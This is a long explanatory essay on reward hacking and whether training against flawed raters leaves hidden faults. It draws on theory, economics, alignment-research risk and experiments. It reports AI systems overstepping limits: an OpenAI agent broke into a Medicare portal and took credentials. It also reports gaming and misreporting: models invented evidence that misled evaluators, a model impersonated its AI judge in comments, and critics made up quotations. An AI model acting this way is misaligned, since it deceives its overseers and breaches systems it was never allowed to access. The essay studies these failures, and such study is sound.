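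All of these categories describe a limit that no training run reaches. The rare-fake case is technically benign by the 2025 definition, because no fake looks more than 10 standard deviations better than average. A developer who accepted only outputs that look at least 11 standard deviations better would therefore get only genuine, superb ones. But finding a single genuine output beyond even 10 would take about 10^23 attempts. The outcome of a real training run depends on the size of the errors within its reach.

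### Staying where the measurement was made

Experiments with simulated agents had already shown that a positive correlation offers limited protection. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents with nine flawed rewards across four environments (traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose monitoring and an Atari game). Optimising five of the nine led to low true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent's network passed a certain size.

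In one traffic task, the true aim was to shorten commutes, but the flawed reward was average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most vehicles were already on the motorway, but the stopped car never completed its commute.

Pan and colleagues checked whether their flawed rewards had simply been poor approximations of the true ones. They compared the flawed and true rewards within the first 1% of training and again when the agent scored highest on the flawed reward. In most cases, the correlation was lower at the later point but strongly positive at both, and agents still exploited the flawed reward. However, the pairs of rewards with the highest correlations showed no exploitation, and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most. The correlation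 therefore helped predict the risk, and an optimist can fairly say that very good raters are safer than moderately good ones.

Average speed was the exception, with a negative correlation in those tests. But *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured it under a model of ordinary human driving and found that higher speeds clearly correlated with shorter commutes. Ordinary drivers rarely stop on slip roads indefinitely, so speed is a good measure when they are driving, but it may not be when drivers behave differently.

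Laidlaw and colleagues built this into their definitions. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference policy is the one whose behaviour the designers had in mind. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A model that merely fails to improve on the reference policy doesn't meet this definition, so the rare-fake case with average fakes narrowly fails to count as reward hacking.

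They then proved a lower bound on improvement:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is based on the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, and equals the average of that ratio over the new policy's actions, minus 1. The bound requires that every action the new policy takes be one the reference policy sometimes takes.

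When a developer picks the best-looking of n outputs, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). In the bell-curve case with a correlation of r = 0.8, the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.37 standard deviations for the best of 10, but the average gain is actually 1.2. For n above 21, the theorem guarantees no gain. Picking from 1,000 outputs may work very well or be useless, depending on the tail of the distribution, and a bound that uses only r is not enough to determine which.

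Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² during training. RLHF already penalises movement away from the starting model, but usually measures it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can stay small even if the model occasionally produces extreme outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if ξ has a heavy tail, a model can behave almost exactly like the starting model, very rarely produce an output with an enormous ξ, and so earn an arbitrarily high average score without its outputs getting any better.

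Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The starting model then makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. If training raises that to once in 200, the average score rises by more than 5 points. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.07, compared with 5.9 for picking the best-looking of 1,000 outputs, but the χ² divergence is about 25,000.

A ceiling on scores also helps, as Kwa and colleagues note, but it has to be low in the rare-fake case. If raters could score outputs no higher than 5 standard deviations above average, the fakes would still win nearly every time. With a ceiling of 2, about 23 genuine outputs in a batch of 1,000 would tie with the fake. Choosing at random among the tied outputs would yield a fake about 4% of the time and an average quality of 1.8, nearly twice what the developer gets without a ceiling. A simple thumbs-up works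 much like a low ceiling, so crude ratings have an advantage when some outputs look far better than they are.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings, one of which used language models. In the glucose simulation, where the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599 (in thousands). A χ² penalty on changes in both the agent's actions and the situations it reached raised the true reward to −47.6, close to the −43.4 that an agent achieved by training on the true reward. Penalising changes in individual actions alone did not help, because many slightly smaller doses add up to a very different blood-glucose level. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but they differ for agents that take many steps, which is how developers increasingly use language models.

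But the penalty's strength in those results was the one that gave the highest true reward, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, pointed out. A developer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need of a proxy. Liu and colleagues instead considered every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and trained the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This amounts to maximising

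r · (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

with the proxy gain again in standard deviations. For the best of 10 at r = 0.8, the worst case is a gain of 0.41, slightly better than the earlier guarantee of 0.37. Setting either formula to zero gives the same equation, so this guarantee also runs out after 21 outputs. In their experiments, the method achieved better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the actual true reward.

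Their derivation also shows that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be in situations the reference policy never visits. Liu and colleagues had to guess r, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

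A model that stays close to its starting point cannot exploit the raters much, but it also cannot learn to do much that the starting model rarely did. Developers use reinforcement learning partly to give models new abilities, and the correlation measured before training is least informative about the outputs that would show those abilities.

### How a rater's errors get their tail

Some reward models seem to have thin tails, which gives some reason for optimism. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searching for texts that scored unusually high. The scores looked mostly close to normally distributed. They found some high-scoring gibberish, but a model that produced the highest-scoring gibberish 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of more than 13. They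 also proved that if errors are thin-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is thin-tailed and has no ceiling, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

However, they think that independence probably fails in practice, and they measured the distribution of scores, not of errors. The reward models were also small by current standards, and a reward model's own quirks are only one source of ξ. If the people who supplied the rankings were fooled, a reward model that reproduces those rankings perfectly will also reproduce their errors, without producing any unusual scores.

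Whether a human rater's errors have thin tails probably depends on how the rater reaches a verdict. Suppose a rater judges an essay by dozens of small impressions, some too generous and some too harsh. If the impressions are largely independent, their sum will roughly follow a bell curve, and an essay would need a little undeserved credit in many places at once to look far better than it is. The risk is greater when one piece of evidence decides the verdict, because a single trick can then move an output from failure to full marks. The agent that hid its errors only had to keep them out of the log, and Opus 4.5's unfinished conversion looked complete because the existing tests passed.

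If that is right, automatic tests don't always make ratings safer. A good test catches faults that a tired person would miss, which raises the correlation, but it may also give full marks to anything that gets round it. Combining different checks makes the verdict depend less on any one of them, though this helps less if the same omission gets past them all.

The amount of optimisation matters as much as the tail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, an agent capable enough to find the true optimum of such a reward tends to cause a catastrophe, because specifying a safe reward would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces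 valuable results. It describes most reward hacking in the earlier literature as harmless, and notes that designers can typically fix the objective. The theorem assumes that the reward stays fixed. Real developers revise their rewards between models, but they can only respond to failures that somebody notices.

The correlation is more likely to survive training when tails are thin and optimisation is limited than when tails are heavy and optimisation is strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation doesn't establish that maximising a proxy is safe, though not every proxy becomes harmful. The theorems don't establish which conditions hold for human raters. Repeating the original measurement on a larger random sample would be an inefficient way to find out, because the outputs that would settle the question are rare until training makes them common. A developer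 would learn more by taking a model already trained against those raters and checking whether the outputs they score highest are as good as they look.

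## Why the remaining harm may gather in hard-to-check, high-stakes work

Suppose a developer checks a trained model in this way and finds that the raters miss two thirds of its remaining faults. This may only mean that the training worked, even though it seems to support the pessimists.

Suppose the untrained model makes 110 faults in a batch of work, and raters would catch 100 of them and miss 10. Training then removes all but five of the 100 that raters would catch. The table uses invented numbers to show three possibilities for the 10 that they would miss.

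| | Faults raters catch | Faults raters miss | Missed share of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| After training, if missed faults become rarer | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| After training, if missed faults stay the same | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| After training, if missed faults become more common | 5 | 25 | 83% |

If the number of missed faults stays the same, their share of all faults still rises from 9% to 67%, because most of the other faults have gone. The share rises even if training removes six of the ten missed faults. Only the last row shows *displacement*, in which training against the faults that raters catch produces more of the faults that they miss. The fraction of missed misbehaviour that disappears along with the caught kind, g, is 0.6 when training removes six missed faults, 0 when their number stays the same, and −1.5 in the displacement case.

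Training can reduce total harm even with displacement. Suppose each fault that raters would catch does 1 unit of harm and each fault they would miss does 5. The untrained model then does 150 units of harm. After training, the total is 25, 55 or 130, so even the worst outcome is an improvement. Training would increase total harm only if the missed faults rose from 10 to more than 29.

The result changes if people review the work before using it. A reviewer who notices the same faults as the raters would have caught the 100 visible ones anyway, so only the missed faults did harm. They caused 50 units of harm before training and cause 20, 50 or 125 afterwards. If the number of missed faults stays the same, training has saved the reviewer a lot of work but prevented no harm. If it rises to 25, training has more than doubled the harm.

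The same number of missed faults can also do more harm if people become less careful. Before training, there are ten visible faults for every hidden one, so readers learn to check closely. After training, there is only one visible fault for every two hidden ones, so the work looks clean and readers have less reason to check it.

### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out in detail how the pessimists' argument applies to alignment research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan to let AI agents do a growing share of this research. At each stage, people and the current agents study the next, more capable model and estimate how likely it is to be *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the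 new model, which then joins the research on its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents are not scheming, and argue that people could still end up trusting a dangerous model.

The concern is with tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more advanced one. Spotting a bus in a photograph doesn't qualify, because people do it reliably even if they can't write down the criteria.

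Training on human approval teaches agents to produce research that looks right to reviewers. On tasks that people judge well, this research will mostly be right. On tasks that people judge badly, training removes the errors that reviewers recognise and leaves the kinds they miss. Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimises AI research for approval more strongly. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

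In most fields, later work exposes the mistakes that reviewers missed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't safely rely on later correction. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may find out only by deploying a misaligned model, which could be catastrophic.

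An assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose researchers start with a 50% estimate that a model is scheming, and each of ten studies halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and the studies provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

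If reviewers remove only the errors they recognise, a safety assessment may still contain the one error that matters, even without displacement. Bowkis and colleagues give more tentative reasons why the number of missed errors might grow. Continued training could make errors increasingly hard to spot, and agents may produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. These are predictions, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current models' research are relatively easy to catch. They suggest testing the problem on tasks that experts can judge but laypeople cannot.

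Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agrees with Leike that people can still understand what current models do by reading the transcripts. Reviewers sometimes want another model's help, but only because there is so much to read. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger says he expects the hard part to come later. As long as a person can recognise a fault in a transcript, developers have a ground truth and can keep working until the fault is gone, and he is confident they can handle such problems. They would lose that ground truth with a system smarter than its overseers, because its faults might be too subtle for anyone to catch.

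On this view, the faults that developers have found and fixed so far were the easy ones, so fixing them is little evidence that developers can find and fix the rest. That may be true, but the argument discounts every success in advance, so its supporters need separate evidence for it. The most useful evidence would come from tasks that raters already judge poorly but where someone else knows the answer.

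### When rewarded work crowds out the rest

Economists have studied displacement in people. Supporters of paying teachers for their students' test scores argued that teachers would work harder. Critics replied that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when each side would be right.

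In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The effort has a private cost, which depends on the whole mixture, and the wage rises with measured performance. Suppose a test measures basic skills perfectly and thinking skills not at all, and the teacher teaches some of both. The best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is then

α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much each unit of effort on one raises the cost of an extra unit of effort on the other. C₂₂ is how much each unit of effort on thinking skills raises the cost of the next unit. The teacher takes C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort away from thinking skills for each unit that the bonus adds to basic skills.

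Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2. If each extra unit of drilling takes a quarter of a unit away from thinking skills, the best bonus is 0.5. If it takes away half a unit, the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate. If it instead adds a quarter of a unit, because teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, the best bonus is 1.5, which is more than the basic skills alone are worth.

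Rewarding the measured task therefore draws effort away from the unmeasured one only if the two compete for effort. If they support each other, the reward improves both.

A starker result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. If giving more attention to punctuality reduces attention to care by the same amount, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. The proof assumes the builder will do a certain amount of work even without a bonus.

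Some of a language model's resources are limited, such as the length of an answer or the number of steps in a run. When long runs are penalized, making the tests pass competes with looking for problems that the tests don't cover. Rereading all of the work helps with both, because it removes faults that the tests catch as well as faults that they miss. Whether tasks compete or support each other is closely related to whether g is negative or positive, and the economic theory doesn't determine which is true of any particular model.

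The comparison with a teacher is also inexact. A bonus changes what the teacher chooses to do, but not the teacher's preferences or how much effort each task takes. Training changes the model itself, and can make either thoroughness or corner-cutting habitual.

Faults can become hidden even when nothing competes for the model's effort. When training teaches a model to stop admitting that it skipped something, reviewers miss a fault they would have caught, even though the model does as much of the job as before.

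Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies that might carry over to AI. An employer can give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. A developer could train one model intensively on work that automatic tests can judge and keep a more lightly trained model for other work, though the second model would probably be less capable. Employers who cannot measure performance well can also restrict what workers do. A developer could block an AI agent's network connection, which would prevent some kinds of harm whether or not a rater would have noticed them.

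### Whether there is time to correct a mistake

In *low stakes alignment*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if any small number of decisions matters very little. People then need to care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it, so developers have time to correct mistakes. A chatbot that suggests recipes would usually be low-stakes. The stakes are high if an agent could quickly corrupt its own training process, because developers might never get the chance to correct it. Christiano calls the problem posed by high-stakes situations "handling catastrophes".

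He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions a system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T

With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a constant of 1, the permitted loss averages 0.1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over a hundred million. The system may behave badly for a while whenever its work changes, but retraining keeps correcting it, and the loss from those periods becomes small when averaged over all decisions.

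Christiano's argument that retraining can achieve this assumes a perfect objective that gives the true value of every decision. He acknowledges that developers cannot compute those values in practice. Raters' verdicts are a poor substitute because a fault that raters always miss can continue indefinitely, even if each instance matters little.

Low stakes therefore don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand the pieces. One reader who later returned to the essay thought existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof. This is more plausible for decisions that people can eventually judge than for those they never understand.

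In high-stakes settings, even perfect detection after the event may come too late. If an act is irreversible and nothing like it occurred in training, raters had no chance to penalize it beforehand, even if every one of them would have condemned it.

### Whether important work is harder to check

None of these arguments shows that the faults raters miss are usually the most harmful ones, and this is the weakest point in the pessimists' case. Faults may gather where raters judge poorly, but raters may judge poorly mainly where mistakes do little harm. For example, people disagree about whether an interpretation of a poem is right, but a wrong one does little damage. A payroll error can hurt thousands of people, but an accountant can check the sums.

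Important work also attracts more scrutiny. A company might have one person glance at a routine email and three people read a contract. If each reviewer misses 40% of faults, independently of the others, all three will miss only about 6%. They will miss more if they share a blind spot. Suppose a tenth of the faults are ones that nobody on the team can recognise, and each reviewer misses a third of the rest. One reviewer still misses 40%, but three together miss about 13%, and adding more reviewers from the same team could never bring that below 10%.

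Another option is to divide an important job into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts may still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Someone also has to combine the parts, and may treat ten studies as independent when they share an assumption.

A customer's careful reviewers can stop a bad contract before anyone signs it, but that alone doesn't change what the model learned in training. If the raters in training spent five minutes on each practice contract, the model may have learned to write contracts that pass a five-minute review, and it may write the same kind for customers who have only five minutes to check them.

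Pessimists can argue that high-stakes work is likely to be hard to check, because people learn to judge well by seeing how things turn out, and they can't risk many mistakes when a single one could be disastrous. This argument is much weaker for surgery and aviation, where the stakes are also high, because a long record of past failures has taught people what to look for. It is strongest for decisions without precedent, such as whether to release an AI system more capable than any before it. The connection is therefore plausible for the work that worries Bowkis and colleagues, but doubtful as a general rule.

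Poor detection can also increase harm directly. Suppose a fault does c units of harm a day, and each day there is a probability δ that someone notices and stops it. On average it lasts 1/δ days and does c/δ units of harm. If two faults do the same harm per day, one with a 50% daily chance of discovery lasts two days on average, while one with a 2% chance lasts 50 days and does 25 times as much harm. This applies to errors that keep running, such as a wrong formula in a billing system, but not to a single act that does all its damage at once.

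### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company did not notice for nearly eight weeks. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). When the model struggled to get the information, it gained access to non-public parts of a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server.

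The exact time comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The date of discovery comes from Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June, US time (about 4–5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia) | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
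| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, an AI platform, and OpenAI starts to review its models' earlier activity |
| 11 August | The review finds the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach |
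| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

The eight-week delay seems to have had more to do with when anyone looked than with how hard the breach was to recognise, and it does not show that the model hid anything. OpenAI found the breach by going back through the records of what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, he said this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to notify the government of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours, though that figure is the company's own.

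Pessimists can still cite this case. A grader that saw only the final answer about spending on medicines would have had no reason to penalise the break-in, and might have rewarded it if the stolen statistics improved the answer. The harm also took time to work out. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later it stated publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things.

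Optimists can reply that the known damage was limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records. At the same parliamentary hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. The breach shows that a serious act can go unnoticed for weeks, but one case is not enough to conclude that unnoticed acts are generally more harmful than noticed ones.

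Australia now plans to make AI companies report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A duty to report could shorten the month between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the weeks before the discovery. Live monitoring can shorten those weeks when the misbehaviour is easy to recognise, as a break-in usually is. It would help much less with a subtle error in a safety assessment, because reviewers could read the whole document and still approve it.

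## Experiments on what training leaves behind

An experiment can distinguish displacement from successful training by comparing how many mistakes raters approve before and after training. The tasks need known answers, because otherwise the experimenters would miss the same mistakes as the raters.

### More approval for wrong answers

Wen and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on two models that each had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. One model, built on Llama 2, answered questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), and the model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The other model, built on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied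 with the problem, 34 on average.

For the programs, training used the proxy that rewarded any program passing the two simplest tests. For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One was specific to the task and learned to imitate people's verdicts on the same kind of answers and arguments. The other was a general model that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to the same prompt.

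Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer to a question was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 problems from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them.

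| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators liked the trained models' work more, although it was hardly any better.

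The bottom row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the number of wrong outputs is the same on both sides of each arrow. The rise therefore can't be due to training removing the mistakes that were easy to spot. Evaluators approved about 30 of every 100 wrong programs before training and 48 afterwards, which is displacement. If we treat the evaluators as the raters, g (the share of missed misbehaviour that disappears) was about −0.6 for the programs and between −0.5 and −0.6 for the questions.

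The question task was hard to judge because few people can read 4,000 words in three minutes. Evaluators' verdicts were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model's training, and more than half the time after training with the task-specific reward.

The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the question-answering model often undermined its own wrong answers by switching from one option to the other partway through, or by quoting something irrelevant. After training, it kept to one answer and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that persuaded at least one evaluator.

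Training also changed the wrong programs. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators found their logic harder to follow and had to rely on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was written clearly enough for the evaluator to find the error.

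Evaluators don't seem to have made more errors out of laziness, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question settings and for 90% in programming, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. However, only ten people judged programs, and the rise in their error rate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

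As a control, the team trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased far less than under the flawed rewards. On the questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because this training did not reward the model for convincing explanations. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the harm came from what the flawed rewards failed to measure rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

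### Whether the experiment was a fair test

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as a standard form of RLHF. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* that faults in the code had made the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit.

They had originally planned to build on the experiment. When they ran the code for the question task, they noticed that the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, either always A or always B. The version of the model from before reinforcement learning already answered B in 88.5% of cases. That made them suspicious enough to go through the code, where they found two problems with the question task:

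- The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible, but could not check it.
- The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut it to 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, it judged that 86–88% of the short ones did not contain enough information to settle the question.

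When a model can't find out the answer, it has to guess. If the reward model can't check that guess, it can reward only the presentation, so we would expect training to produce better arguments for wrong answers.

The alleged faults in the programming task are milder. The code cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

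They then reran one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward model. With the original code, they got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes:

1. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts.
3. They had the model reason before answering, and told the reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the passage word for word.

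Training against a learned reward now raised the model's accuracy on the task from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 50%. An appendix describing the training curves gives the rise as 36% to 70%.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, rerun the task-specific reward, or retrain the programming model. They had an academic budget, and a single run took about three days on eight specialised processors.

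In a further run, Chandna and colleagues again withheld the text from both models but kept the newer language model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole cause of that pattern, although they at one point say it is. The newer model or the new instructions must also matter, but they did not test those two changes separately.

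Their definition of failure is also narrower than the one in the original study. Wen and colleagues were concerned with approval rising while correctness did not. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could become more persuasive without becoming any less accurate, and only human evaluators could show whether it had become more persuasive.

The original team replied that it had limited the reward model deliberately, to reproduce the weakness of people with little time, who can't check a long text. The team had not told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for deception, and noted that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of these choices. They add that judges in the earlier research that inspired the design also lacked the full text but had help, including a tool that verified quotations.

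The reply is only partly convincing. Raters do often approve claims they have no time to check, and it is reasonable to study what training does in that case. But a hurried person with the passage can still look up a suspicious quotation, as the evaluators in this experiment could, while the reward model couldn't look anything up. Raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the model was given so little of the passage.

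Despite the challenge, the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs still stands, and nobody has shown that the team miscounted. The programming result is stronger than the question-task result, though it relies on ten students and a proxy made of two easy tests. The claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect does not hold up for the question task and remains unproven for programming.

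Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. Their corrected run supports a central part of the optimists' case. Once the reward model could compare the argument with the passage, giving the right answer became a practical way to earn a high score, and the model being trained learned to do so.

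### Stronger models and a weaker judge

More recent evidence comes from much more capable models, judged by an AI instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training, judged each solution eight separate times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The team had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

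They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects.

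The judge's MCC fell steadily during training while the reward rose, but a falling MCC does not establish displacement. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the judge approves all 60 right ones, rejects 32 wrong ones and approves 8 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.84. If training then turns 28 of the 32 rejected answers into right ones that the judge approves, and changes nothing else, the MCC falls to 0.55, even though the model has made no new mistakes and the judge's standard is the same.

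Accuracy on problems kept out of training gives clearer evidence. It rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising, so the model was getting better at persuading the judge as it got worse at mathematics.

It often used crude methods, such as adding comments to its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

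A person skimming a few of these solutions would probably have noticed something odd, so they were hard to detect only for this judge. Optimists can point out that a second rater with different weaknesses might have caught the trick early. But developers use AI judges partly because people can't read everything, and a team without an answer key would have seen only a rising reward.

Kenton and colleagues had more success when they added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The same underlying model learned both roles. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

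Some of that stability may come from gentler training. The team quartered the learning rate when it added the critic, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Still, late in training the solutions no longer showed the impersonation that nearly all solutions had shown without a critic.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic often made up quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic made this weaker judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restrictions,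 debate training will probably end with the judge being exploited.

Two side experiments bear on whether caught and missed misbehaviour share a cause. In one, the team instructed the model to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to a peak similar to the ordinary model's, with or without a critic. Even an imperfect judge rewarded right answers often enough that honest work was the better option for a while. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, however, that training can override an instruction in a prompt much more easily than a habit the model has already learned.

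The other result supports the pessimists' view. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model's gains with the judge carried over to new problems better than its gains from training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem requires different mathematics. If the same is true of other raters, a model could learn a trick from a few tasks and use it on many others, including ones the rater would otherwise have judged well.

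How the judge gives its verdict also matters. In a preliminary run, the team had the judge choose the better of two solutions, much as raters do in ordinary RLHF, hoping that seeing a correct solution would help it spot an incorrect one. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

### Which mistakes the judges miss

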